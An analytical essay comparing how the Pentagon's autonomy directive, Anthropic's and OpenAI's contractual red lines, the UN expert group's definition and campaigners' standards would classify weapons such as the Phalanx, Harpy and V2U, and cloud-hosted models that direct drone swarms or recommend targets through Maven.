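Horowitz thinks the ethical case against autonomous weapons is "not that persuasive" so long as a human remains responsible for using them. He told Schneider that if a machine hits the intended target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old, it "seems like a better weapon system". He thinks people often present concerns about reliability as moral objections. Militaries share those concerns, because commanders whose lives depend on a weapon want it to be reliable, and they test weapons to see whether they are.

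The campaigners accept part of this. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN expert group, welcomed draft language recognising that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. That language is consistent with Horowitz's view, but he and the campaigners disagree about whether making a named commander responsible for the decision is enough.

In the same round of talks, Stop Killer Robots warned that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons, which follow fixed rules, will behave. It said that more complex systems could not be reliably tested this way, and that many could not be under meaningful human control at all. If so, the commander is accountable for something she could not have predicted. A court might find it unfair to punish her, or might punish her anyway without making the next attack any safer.

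Horowitz could reply that a commander who uses an unpredictable weapon is already at fault, and that a proper test programme would keep such a weapon from reaching her. He more or less agrees with the campaign about language models. He says it is hard to work out how to test them for such uses, and he can't easily imagine a weapon built around one passing the Pentagon's review. They disagree mainly about the narrower algorithms he favours, such as a classifier that recognises tanks. Forty years of experience with ship-defence guns does not settle that disagreement, because he says those guns mostly use essentially deterministic software, which the campaign thinks testers can handle.

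Another answer is that outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon's safeguards work. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. In 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Horowitz explicitly assumes that the Pentagon follows its own rules, and he too wants either a new policy or much better public documentation of the current one.

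The proposed ban on targeting people rests on a different objection, which better testing would not remove. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called weapons that could by themselves target and attack human beings "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". Making fewer mistakes than a tired teenager would not make such a weapon acceptable to someone who holds this view. Horowitz's comparison assumes that what matters is who gets hit, but these critics also care whether a person or a machine chose the target.

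Scharre's concern in the Odd Lots interview falls between the two positions. He said wars could become more destructive if nobody *feels* morally responsible for killing. A commander can be fully accountable under the rules and still feel very little about a target she never saw. Horowitz's argument about legal responsibility doesn't answer the empirical question of whether this would happen.

### Scharre on who sets the rules

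In the same interview, Scharre said the two sides were fighting over who sets the rules for military AI. The dispute was not really about fully autonomous weapons today, he said, because nobody was seriously proposing to let current AI make life-and-death targeting decisions by itself. He traced the conflict to the demand for "any lawful use" in the Pentagon's January strategy. He also worried about a race to the bottom, in which the least cautious company wins the contract.

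This would explain why the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on a contract even though Parnell and Amodei described the weapons they rejected in almost the same words. It also fits Amodei's refusal to let the Pentagon waive his limits at its own discretion. OpenAI's published clause, by contrast, leaves the government in control of the rule.

But whoever sets the rule still has to decide what it covers. Scharre told the podcast that no definition is universally accepted, though the core idea is a weapon that chooses its own targets. In his 4 March CNAS article, he argued that the larger problem is how humans can keep control of a war fought at machine speed. As militaries hand over more tasks, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, people will be unable to supervise it all effectively and will have to trust the system. He wants rules mainly so that weapons work as intended,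 and does not consider autonomy inherently illegal or unethical. That puts him close to Horowitz, who worries most about senior commanders trusting AI advice too much.

### The UN expert group's definition

Countries have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible "instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and revised a "rolling text" from 2024. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), in September 2025 42 countries were ready to negotiate from that text, and a year later more than 70 were.

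The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, sets out the agreed wording. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

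The UN group's definition appears to include supervised weapons because it depends on what a system is capable of. A weapon that can kill without human intervention has that capability even when an operator is ready to stop it. The Pentagon's directive also includes supervised weapons, while Anthropic's phrase most likely excludes them. The group's definition is narrower than the directive's in one respect, because it requires loss of life. Read literally, it might exclude a gun that only ever destroys unmanned missiles.

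Sari is more concerned about "operating together". Earlier drafts, including GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination". That wording would have excluded, for example, a military weather station whose data a missile battery can use but doesn't need in order to fire. The chair said the new words mean the same thing. Sari doubts this because modern networks combine sensors, software and weapons in ways that change from hour to hour. One sensor may spot a target, a separate program may check it, and any of several weapons may attack it. Software that is merely able to contribute to such an attack might count as part of a weapon, and might then need a legal review as one.

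SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that an earlier rolling text would not cover AI decision support systems. Under the final wording, this is less certain for a language model connected to a network that can fire by itself. A model that only gives an officer a list of targets should still not be covered, provided nothing can act on the list without her.

Reactions to the text were mixed. Before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the draft definition "workable and principled" and warned against weakening it. Afterwards, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the text did not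 reflect all the progress made but was good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

### The November 2026 review conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to do so. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. A majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

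The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that on the last night Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by 3:30 a.m. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its content and legal status open. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. He is specific about Russia's role. He also blames the United States for helping to cut down the text, but doesn't identify an American objection that decided the outcome.

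The expert group's definition is therefore not binding, and the countries that wrote it have not agreed on what anyone may do with the weapons it describes. A protocol requiring human control could have mattered a great deal for OpenAI if the United States had joined it, because there would then have been a law for OpenAI's contract clause to refer to.

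## Which weapons each wording covers

Seven weapons show how these wordings differ in practice: the Phalanx gun on American warships, a missile that homes in on radars, Israel's Harpy, a Ukrainian drone that finishes its attack after being jammed, a munition that searches for one model of tank, the Altius drone from the American company Anduril, and Russia's V2U.

The test assumes that Claude or an OpenAI model replaces the software in each weapon and takes over whatever target selection that software does. Nobody has publicly reported such a use. Because the directive binds only the Pentagon, the test also assumes that American forces are using the foreign weapons.

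Several of the wordings can be read in more than one way, and the test uses the reading that the texts best support. On those readings, Anthropic's phrase leaves out weapons that a person supervises, and "autonomous" in OpenAI's announced red line means what it means in the directive. OpenAI's contract clause applies only where Pentagon policy requires an operator to choose the targets or supervise the weapon. The campaigners' standard combines meaningful human control with the ban on targeting people that Human Rights Watch (2023) also proposed.

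### A gun that fires by itself while its crew watches

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun for shooting at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy, it automatically detects, tracks and engages them, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Horowitz told Schneider that an operator can switch on its automatic mode when too many missiles are coming in. From then on the gun selects each target, while the operator watches and can stop it.

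The directive classes the Phalanx in this mode as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and exempts it from senior review when it defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles. Even so, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that operators of such guns may be too slow to prevent a mistaken engagement, although they can stop it from continuing.

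In 2015 the crews of these guns were always close enough to disable them by hand. The Pentagon no longer requires this. Scharre noted that the 2023 directive, unlike the older version, lets the Pentagon put a supervised defensive weapon on an uncrewed vessel without senior approval. The supervisor of such a weapon would depend on a communications link. If the enemy jammed the link, the gun might keep selecting targets with nobody able to stop it, and it would arguably be fully autonomous in Anthropic's sense until the link came back.

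Anthropic's phrase probably doesn't cover a Phalanx gun on a crewed ship. Scharre and Horowitz reported in 2015 that people often used "fully autonomous" for machines that humans could not stop. This supports the narrower reading, even though Horowitz now says nobody knows what the phrase means. But some people use it more broadly. In a July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan applies it to any weapon able and authorised to select and engage targets without human intervention. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits that description.

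If Anthropic meant the phrase as Tan does, only its exception for missile defence could exempt the Phalanx from the red line. That exception might be too narrow, because the current version of the gun can also fire at helicopters and small, fast boats, which often have people in them.

OpenAI's announced red line rules out the Phalanx gun, because it is autonomous under the directive's definition. The contract clause probably doesn't rule it out, because Pentagon policy requires only an operator who can intervene, and the Phalanx has one. The campaigners would allow the gun only if that operator has meaningful control, which is doubtful when a missile is seconds away. Scharre and Horowitz note that Human Rights Watch has called defensive systems like this one "precursors" of the weapons it fears.

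### A particular target or a kind of target

An American pilot can destroy an air-defence radar with a HARM, or high-speed anti-radiation missile. Horowitz described to Schneider how such missiles work. The pilot decides that a certain enemy radar is a legitimate target and fires. After some distance the missile switches on a seeker, detects a radar and flies into it. Nobody supervises or controls the missile after launch, and if the radar is on top of a school, the missile hits the school.

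The directive still classes the missile as semi-autonomous, because the pilot chose the radar. The Harpy also destroys radars, but its maker, IAI, says on its website that crews can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location". It flies a search pattern over an area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria. The directive would class it as an unsupervised autonomous weapon and require senior review for its use in attack.

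Scharre and Horowitz explain the difference between the two weapons by how long each can fly. A HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. If no radar is in front of it when the seeker switches on, the missile is wasted. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, which takes at least 2.7 hours, and CEPA, a think tank, says it can search for up to nine hours. The Harpy's sensor may be no more sophisticated than the HARM's, but its crew can send it after a kind of target because it has time to find one.

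This also means the HARM's pilot can find out whether that particular radar is next to a school, while the Harpy's crew would have to check every place in the search area where a radar might be.

IAI (2025) calls the Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its brochure. Independent accounts agree, which matters because sales material is weak evidence, and Tan warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The Harpy is the clearest example of what Anthropic's phrase covers, since it selects the target itself and nobody supervises it.

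The munition that hunts for one model of tank works in much the same way. In the version Horowitz described, it flies to an area and runs an image classifier on each object it sees until it finds a Russian tank, which it destroys. The United States once developed an experimental weapon of this type, the low-cost autonomous attack system, but never deployed it. The task is harder than the Harpy's, because a radar gives off a signal while a tank may look like other vehicles. That difference affects the weapon's reliability but not its class. Narrowing the target description from "tank" to a single model doesn't change the class either.

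In Ukraine, a pilot steers an attack drone over a video link and picks a target. If jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, software in some drones can complete the attack. Transformer gives the example of the Bumblebee, which can finish an attack by itself once a person has selected the target. Under the directive, these drones are semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the target. Amodei probably had this kind of weapon in mind when he supported partially autonomous ones.

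The answer changes if jamming starts before the pilot has picked a target. Horowitz said that such a drone may carry a library of targets it is allowed to hit. The drone remains semi-autonomous if it uses the library only to keep tracking the vehicle the pilot chose, but it is autonomous if it uses the library to find its own target. Anthropic's phrase covers the autonomous case because the pilot can no longer intervene. An American drone designed to find its own targets when jammed would need senior review even if its crews rarely used that feature.

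The campaigners would probably accept both the HARM and the drone whose pilot has picked the target, but that depends on how strictly they define control. Scharre and Horowitz objected in 2015 that standards proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, would, if applied strictly, ban types of weapon that armies have used since the invention of the catapult. The campaigners have more reason to worry about the Harpy, because a crew that launches a weapon to search for hours has less control over what it hits than an officer who limits the search to one hour in an empty valley. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) includes a smaller relative, the Mini Harpy, among the weapons it examines.

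### What a weapon can do and what its users intend

Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves and hunt in coordinated groups, according to Tan's article in Just Security. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", who supervises it and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort when the drone finds a possible target. If so, users run the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could work as an autonomous one.

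Tan concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because people choose to let it act alone. The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they "can" do but semi-autonomous ones by what people intend them to do, so the Altius could meet both definitions at once. Scharre and Horowitz proposed a definition in 2015 that avoids this overlap by covering only weapons *intended* to select and engage targets that no human has chosen, but the directive's 2023 revision kept "can".

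The directive's approval rules mostly resolve the overlap, because a weapon meant to have an autonomous mode normally needs senior review. If Anduril delivered the Altius with a setting for attacking without the operator's consent, the Pentagon would have to put the drone through senior review, even if commanders told their crews never to use that setting. It would not have to do so if it bought the drone only for an exempt use, such as defending ships. If Anduril left the setting out, the drone would not need review merely because its software was good enough to attack alone.

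It is unclear whether OpenAI's announced red line would keep its model out of an Altius whose operator approves every attack. The red line concerns "autonomous weapons systems", which could mean any drone with an autonomous mode or only a drone using that mode. The contract clause doesn't settle the question either. If officials approved the Altius only as semi-autonomous, Pentagon policy would require the operator to select the targets, and the clause would bar an OpenAI model from selecting them instead. If officials also approved an autonomous mode, and only a unit's own procedures required the operator's consent, the answer would depend on whether those procedures count as "Department policy".

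Much of what outsiders know about Russia's V2U comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Tan writes that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but also says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest.

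These two statements are compatible only if true autonomy requires more than the directive does. Bondar and Mande seem to think it does, requiring a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. Under the directive, a weapon only has to select and engage targets. A drone would meet the directive's standard but not theirs if it flew a preset route to a preset area and attacked the first truck it recognised there.

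If the reports are accurate, the V2U is an unsupervised autonomous weapon, and both Anthropic's phrase and OpenAI's red line cover it. But reports about what a drone can do don't establish how its crews use it. A 2021 UN report described forces in Libya using the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked without any link to an operator and was therefore fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputed this and says that an operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. Examining a V2U's wreckage might reveal what its software could do, but probably wouldn't reveal what its crew had allowed it to do.

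### The results

| Weapon | Directive's class | Anthropic: is it "fully autonomous"? | Does OpenAI's announced red line prohibit it? | Does OpenAI's contract clause prohibit it? | Campaigners' standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Unclear; depends on whether the crew can intervene in time |
| Radar-homing missile (HARM) | Semi-autonomous | No | No | No | Probably allowed |
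| Harpy | Autonomous, without supervision | Yes | Yes | Probably not, once officials approve it | Unclear; long searches weaken control |
| Ukrainian drone, jammed after the pilot picks a target | Semi-autonomous | No | No | No | Probably allowed |
| Munition hunting one model of tank | Autonomous, without supervision | Yes | Yes | Probably not, once officials approve it | Unclear; depends on limits of time and area |
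| Altius, as its operators reportedly use it | Semi-autonomous in use; needs approval as autonomous if it has an autonomous mode | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| V2U, if the reports are accurate | Autonomous, without supervision | Yes | Yes | Probably not, once officials approve it | Unclear; banned if it targets people |

OpenAI's red line covers more of these weapons than Anthropic's phrase. It applies whenever the machine chooses the target, even if a crew is standing by to switch the machine off. Anthropic's phrase applies only if the machine chooses the target and nobody supervises it. Neither covers the HARM, because a person chooses the radar it attacks, even though nobody can stop the missile once it is in the air.

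The contract clause does not clearly prohibit any of the seven, though it would bar an OpenAI model from choosing the HARM's target radar in place of the pilot. Whether it prohibits the weapons that nobody supervises depends on official approval, and the Pentagon may not have approved any weapon like the Harpy for attack. Tan thinks the natural reading of the directive is that the American military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, but the directive sets out who must approve such weapons and does not list what they have approved. His better evidence is that nobody has reported one in American service. He adds that some projects could eventually produce one, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

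### A tank formation that scatters

Tan's main complaint about the definitions is that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bound a "specific target group" must be. In his example in Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan asks whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

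At launch the swarm is semi-autonomous, because the directive lists a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group. Suppose the formation has 12 tanks. The officer's target is most naturally those 12 vehicles, even if they drive apart. The drones can then attack them one by one and the swarm remains semi-autonomous, provided the drones can still distinguish them from other tanks. They can do this if a surveillance drone has followed all 12 and keeps sending their positions to the swarm.

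Without that tracking, the drones have only a description of the tanks and their last known position. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could have gone up to 10 kilometres in any direction in 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. If they attack any tank of the right model they find there, they are attacking a type of target. The directive says that a type is not a specific target group, so the swarm is then an autonomous weapon. Drawing a boundary around the search area doesn't change this, because a munition that hunts for tanks in a single valley is still autonomous.

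The case is harder to classify if the tanks have moved only 300 metres, into a small wood, and the officer has good reason to think no others are nearby. The best guide is the directive's rule that crews of "fire and forget" missiles must "maximize the probability" that the seeker detects only the selected targets. The drones resemble such a missile if they can scan the whole wood at once, but are more like the Harpy if they have to search one wood after another.

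Scharre and Horowitz make a similar distinction for the sensor fuzed weapon, which releases several small munitions that each home in on a tank. It can hit many tanks at once but cannot search several kilometres for them, so it is useful only if the person launching it knows where that particular group of tanks is.

The directive also calls for the swarm to break off or consult the operator if it cannot find the formation. With a working link, the drones could send back pictures, and the officer could choose among the tanks in them. If the enemy has jammed the link, a swarm approved only as semi-autonomous must break off. One approved as an autonomous weapon could keep searching if the officer intended this and the approval covered it.

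Tan writes that the directive's examples "could suggest" that categories such as "any armored vehicle" are too broad. The definition's next sentence, which he does not quote, expressly excludes general classes and types of target, so it answers much of his complaint. Scharre called this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 revision, because the term it defines had caused considerable confusion.

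But Tan is right that the directive does not define the limits of a group. It does not specify how far apart the tanks may be, how old a sighting may be, or whether three tanks that join the formation after the officer has seen it become part of her target. "Maximize the probability" also sets no minimum, so a crew that has done its best might be 95% sure that only the right tanks are in view, or only 60% sure.

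Tan also thinks it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm broke the laws of war. The type rule doesn't help settle who is responsible. If the commander knew that the drones would start searching once the formation scattered, she accepted that risk when she launched them. If they searched because of a software fault, an attack on the wrong tank would count as an "unintended engagement" under the directive, but the directive doesn't determine who is to blame.

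OpenAI's announced red line would prohibit its model from running the search, because the drones would be selecting their own targets. Anthropic's phrase is harder to apply. If the link is down, nobody is in the loop during the search, but the officer chose the formation 20 minutes earlier, so humans were arguably not out of the loop "entirely". OpenAI's contract clause has the strangest result, because it depends on how officials had approved the swarm. If they had approved it only as semi-autonomous, the clause would bar the model from hunting for the scattered tanks, since Pentagon policy would require the operator to choose them. If they had approved it as autonomous, the clause would probably allow the same search.

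## Whether a model in a data centre can direct an autonomous weapon

OpenAI says the Pentagon cannot put its models inside a weapon like the Harpy because OpenAI supplies them only through the cloud. The models run in data centres, and users reach them over a network. OpenAI wrote in its February blog post that its cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment", which here means running a model on hardware in the weapon itself.

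The argument has a sound military basis, because enemies try to jam the links that drones depend on. A drone that needs a distant data centre to find its target can't find it once the link fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this the strongest operational case for autonomy, since a drone that can act alone will keep operating when its link is lost.

Horowitz told Schneider that he was "reasonably sympathetic" to the distinction between cloud and edge. He expects effective autonomous weapons generally to have no data link, so a model that works only through the cloud could plan operations but could not run such a weapon. He limited this to today's technology and made an exception for weapons under "continuous human oversight", which keep a link.

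That exception matters for OpenAI because the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, and anyone who supervises a drone from a distance needs a link to it. A cloud model could send its choice of targets over the same link. OpenAI's red line covers every autonomous weapon, but OpenAI mentions only fully autonomous ones in its argument about cloud deployment, so cloud deployment cannot enforce the whole red line.

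The argument doesn't fully hold for unsupervised weapons either, because a weapon can be linked to a data centre without being linked to a person. A drone could send video to a cloud model, receive a target in reply and attack it while nobody watched. The directive's definition depends on whether an operator has to intervene, not on where the computer is, so it doesn't support Horowitz's claim that without human oversight there is "by definition" no cloud access. His claim is better understood as a prediction about which weapons would work well in a war.

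Distance alone would not prevent a model in a data centre from directing an autonomous weapon. A data centre in Virginia is about 11,000 kilometres from the Persian Gulf, so a signal through optical fibre takes at least 0.11 seconds to make the round trip. If the model takes another two seconds to answer, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour will have moved about 60 metres, which hardly matters if its target is a parked truck. In that time, a missile flying at a kilometre a second will have moved more than two kilometres, so a cloud model would be a poor choice for defending a ship against one at close range.

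Jamming is the bigger obstacle, but not every enemy can jam every link. Horowitz described Ukrainian efforts to control drones through fibre-optic cables several kilometres long, which would avoid jamming, though somebody could still cut the cable.

### Why Anthropic turned down a cloud-only compromise

Anthropic had considered and rejected a similar arrangement, according to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, published around 1 March and based on a source familiar with the negotiations. The Pentagon would have promised to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons. Claude might have synthesised intelligence before an operation, but it would not have made the decisions to kill.

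Anthropic reasoned that the boundary between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Networks can now connect drones on a battlefield to each other and to data centres. Engineers design the drones to survive without a connection, but the military will always want them connected to the most powerful models, because a better connection makes a drone more intelligent. One aim of the Pentagon's cloud programme, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, is to move computing closer to the fighting. If a model on an Amazon server in Virginia is making battlefield decisions, the source said, its location is ethically "a distinction without much difference". Hvylya's *A gradient, not a wall* quotes more of the article.

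The ethical point is persuasive, since a civilian whom the model mistakes for a soldier suffers the same harm wherever the model runs. But location does affect what a company can check, because OpenAI would find it much harder to run and update its classifiers on a copy inside a drone. Even with a cloud model, what the company can check depends on the contract and the technical arrangements. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Cloud-only deployment can help a company enforce a limit on autonomous weapons, but the company still needs to define that limit.

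According to The Atlantic, the Pentagon offered on the last day of negotiations to remove qualifiers such as "as appropriate" from its promises, but the deal then failed because the two sides disagreed about analysing bulk data on Americans. The cloud proposal therefore does not seem to have decided the outcome.

### From a spoken order to a list of targets

A drone swarm shows how much a cloud model could do without running on any weapon. Suppose an American officer has 40 armed drones near a river and tells the model, "Destroy the rocket launchers on the north bank within the hour, and stay away from the village." The model and the drones then go through five steps.

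| Step | Does the cloud model "direct" a weapon? | Does it do so "independently"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model turns the order into a target type, a search area, a time limit and a no-strike zone | Probably not | No, if the officer checks the result |
| 2. It divides the north bank into 40 sectors and plans the drones' routes | Arguably, since it tells armed drones where to go | Possibly, but it has not chosen a target |
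| 3. It examines the drones' pictures and marks 12 objects as launchers | Not by marking them alone | Depends on who acts on the marks |
| 4. It assigns three drones to each launcher and sends the orders to attack | Yes | Depends on whether the officer approves first |
| 5. The enemy jams the link, and software on each drone guides it to its launcher | Not any longer | Settled at step 4 |

Even the translation in step 1 gives the model some discretion. It has to turn "stay away from the village" into a line on a map, and it might leave a margin of 200 metres or two kilometres, or overlook a farmhouse outside the village. If the officer does not check the line, the model has decided where the drones may attack.

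The model most clearly directs a weapon in step 4. If the officer studies the 12 pictures and approves each target, she has selected the targets, and the drones are semi-autonomous. None of the companies' limits would prohibit that use.

Now suppose the drones attack unless she cancels within 30 seconds. The swarm is then an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. OpenAI's red line would prohibit its model from picking the targets, but Anthropic's phrase probably would not cover the swarm. Whether the contract clause applies depends on what "independently" means and on whether some rule requires human control.

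If nobody sees the 12 pictures, the swarm is fully autonomous even in Anthropic's sense, and a model in a data centre has chosen every target. Each drone needs only enough software to follow the vehicle the model assigned to it, and that software need not come from OpenAI. Some Ukrainian drones can already finish an attack this way after being jammed. So OpenAI's claim that a fully autonomous weapon would require edge deployment is true only of the software that guides the drone at the end, not of the model that selects its target.

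It makes more sense to treat the model and the drones as one autonomous weapon system than to say the drones aren't autonomous because they only attack targets sent from the data centre. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous only if an operator selected the target, and it defines an operator as a person. However, it doesn't specifically address a system spread over a network.

The model could also stop after step 2 and leave the rest to the drones. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) describes software from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that lets groups of drones "find, track, identify, and engage targets" on their own under preset rules. A cloud model that sent such drones to their sectors would help to operate an autonomous weapon without choosing its targets. Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, thinks the word "direct" leaves room for this. She argues that OpenAI could accept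 its models being part of an autonomous weapon as long as they did not make the final decision (The Decoder, *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*).

### The Pentagon's drone-swarm contest

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to take part in a Pentagon project much like this example. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $100 million prize contest for software that lets people control drone swarms by voice. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes five phases that begin with software alone and move to real drones. Later phases call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". A defence official indicated that the drones would be used offensively.

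Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI was a partner of two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected to compete. According to two people familiar with the matter, its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, connect it to weapons or have any authority over targeting. Translating the orders corresponds to step 1 in the example. One of the two bids, led by the vehicle software company Applied Intuition and later reviewed by Bloomberg, placed OpenAI's technology in "mission control".

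Anthropic submitted its own bid to the contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon about its red lines. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not immediately find out why. A person familiar with the bid said Claude would have translated a commander's intent into instructions and coordinated a fleet of drones, but would not have handled autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. Anthropic also wanted the kind of joint research Amodei later offered in public. Its proposed role covered steps 1 and 2, more than OpenAI's reported role.

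The same person said Anthropic did not think the proposed work would cross its red line, even though the project could eventually produce lethal swarms, because a human could still monitor and stop the system. This is strong evidence that Anthropic's ban on "fully autonomous" weapons does not cover weapons that a human supervises, but it comes from one anonymous person and concerns a swarm whose targets Claude would not have chosen.

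Google told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, although its submission had been selected. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). A bid from SpaceX and xAI was also selected.

Translating orders would be part of every attack in the final phase. A company can argue that the translation is harmless because other software does the killing, which is a reasonable argument about who chooses the targets. OpenAI said any support it provided would stay within its usage policies.

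### Targets that a person approves

Most reported use of language models in targeting involves no autonomous weapon. Palantir's Maven Smart System is a decision support system that displays information from satellites, drones and other sources on a digital map and helps staff find and rank targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command already used the system and that a memo from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg would give it stable funding.

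Maven's main attraction is speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026) says that, with language models in the system, the military could process five times as many targets a day. Neither figure measures how many of those targets were correct.

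Maven included Claude when the war with Iran began. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to recommend hundreds of targets in Iran, locate them, rank them and assess whether attacking them would be legal. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but approving each target could have taken longer, because many teams work at once and planners had probably prepared some of the targets before the war.

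Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote on X that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) likewise argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran, though AI changed how it worked. If they are right, Claude did much the same job as the model in step 3 of the example, and people decided what to do with the results.

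The companies' limits do not clearly cover such a system:

- Anthropic's phrase requires taking humans out of the loop "entirely", and a person who approves each target is in the loop.
- OpenAI's red line concerns autonomous weapons, and a crewed bomber attacking an approved target is not one.
- OpenAI's contract clause bans its models from "independently" directing autonomous weapons and from taking over decisions that need human approval. If an officer approves the target, the model has done neither.

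OpenAI's third red line is a better candidate because it prohibits "high-stakes automated decisions", and choosing whom to bomb is a high-stakes decision. A critic could argue that the decision is automated in practice if the officer approves whatever the model proposes. But OpenAI could reply that a decision is not automated if a human approves it, and its only example is "social credit", meaning systems that score citizens' behaviour. OpenAI's July principles address this problem more directly by demanding meaningful human judgment, but that demand may not bind the Pentagon.

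David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. The companies' wordings all broadly rely on that distinction. It works well when the officer has other information about the target, but less well when nearly everything she knows comes from the system that proposed it.

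Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time a person receives an AI system's request to approve a strike, it is too late for her to exercise control. The software may already have selected the pictures she sees and discarded the alternatives. The officer with the 12 pictures can reject a bus that the model labelled a launcher, but she cannot notice a launcher that it left out.

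### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the military's guidance on choosing and attacking targets. It has not published the text, but Bloomberg obtained internal documents and reported on them in June. According to Amoussou's summary of that report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), a human operator starts each action under the existing procedures, whereas the new doctrine envisages systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision.

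Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that this ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The phrase does not establish that, because an "action" could be an attack but could also be a request for another satellite picture or an estimate of likely damage. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement.

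The change could still matter if it reaches the approval step. Suppose Maven sends each proposed target to a launcher unless an officer objects. Maven would then do more than support her decision, and together with the launcher it would work like a supervised autonomous weapon. OpenAI's red line would keep its model out of that arrangement, but Anthropic's phrase probably would not cover it while the officer could still object.

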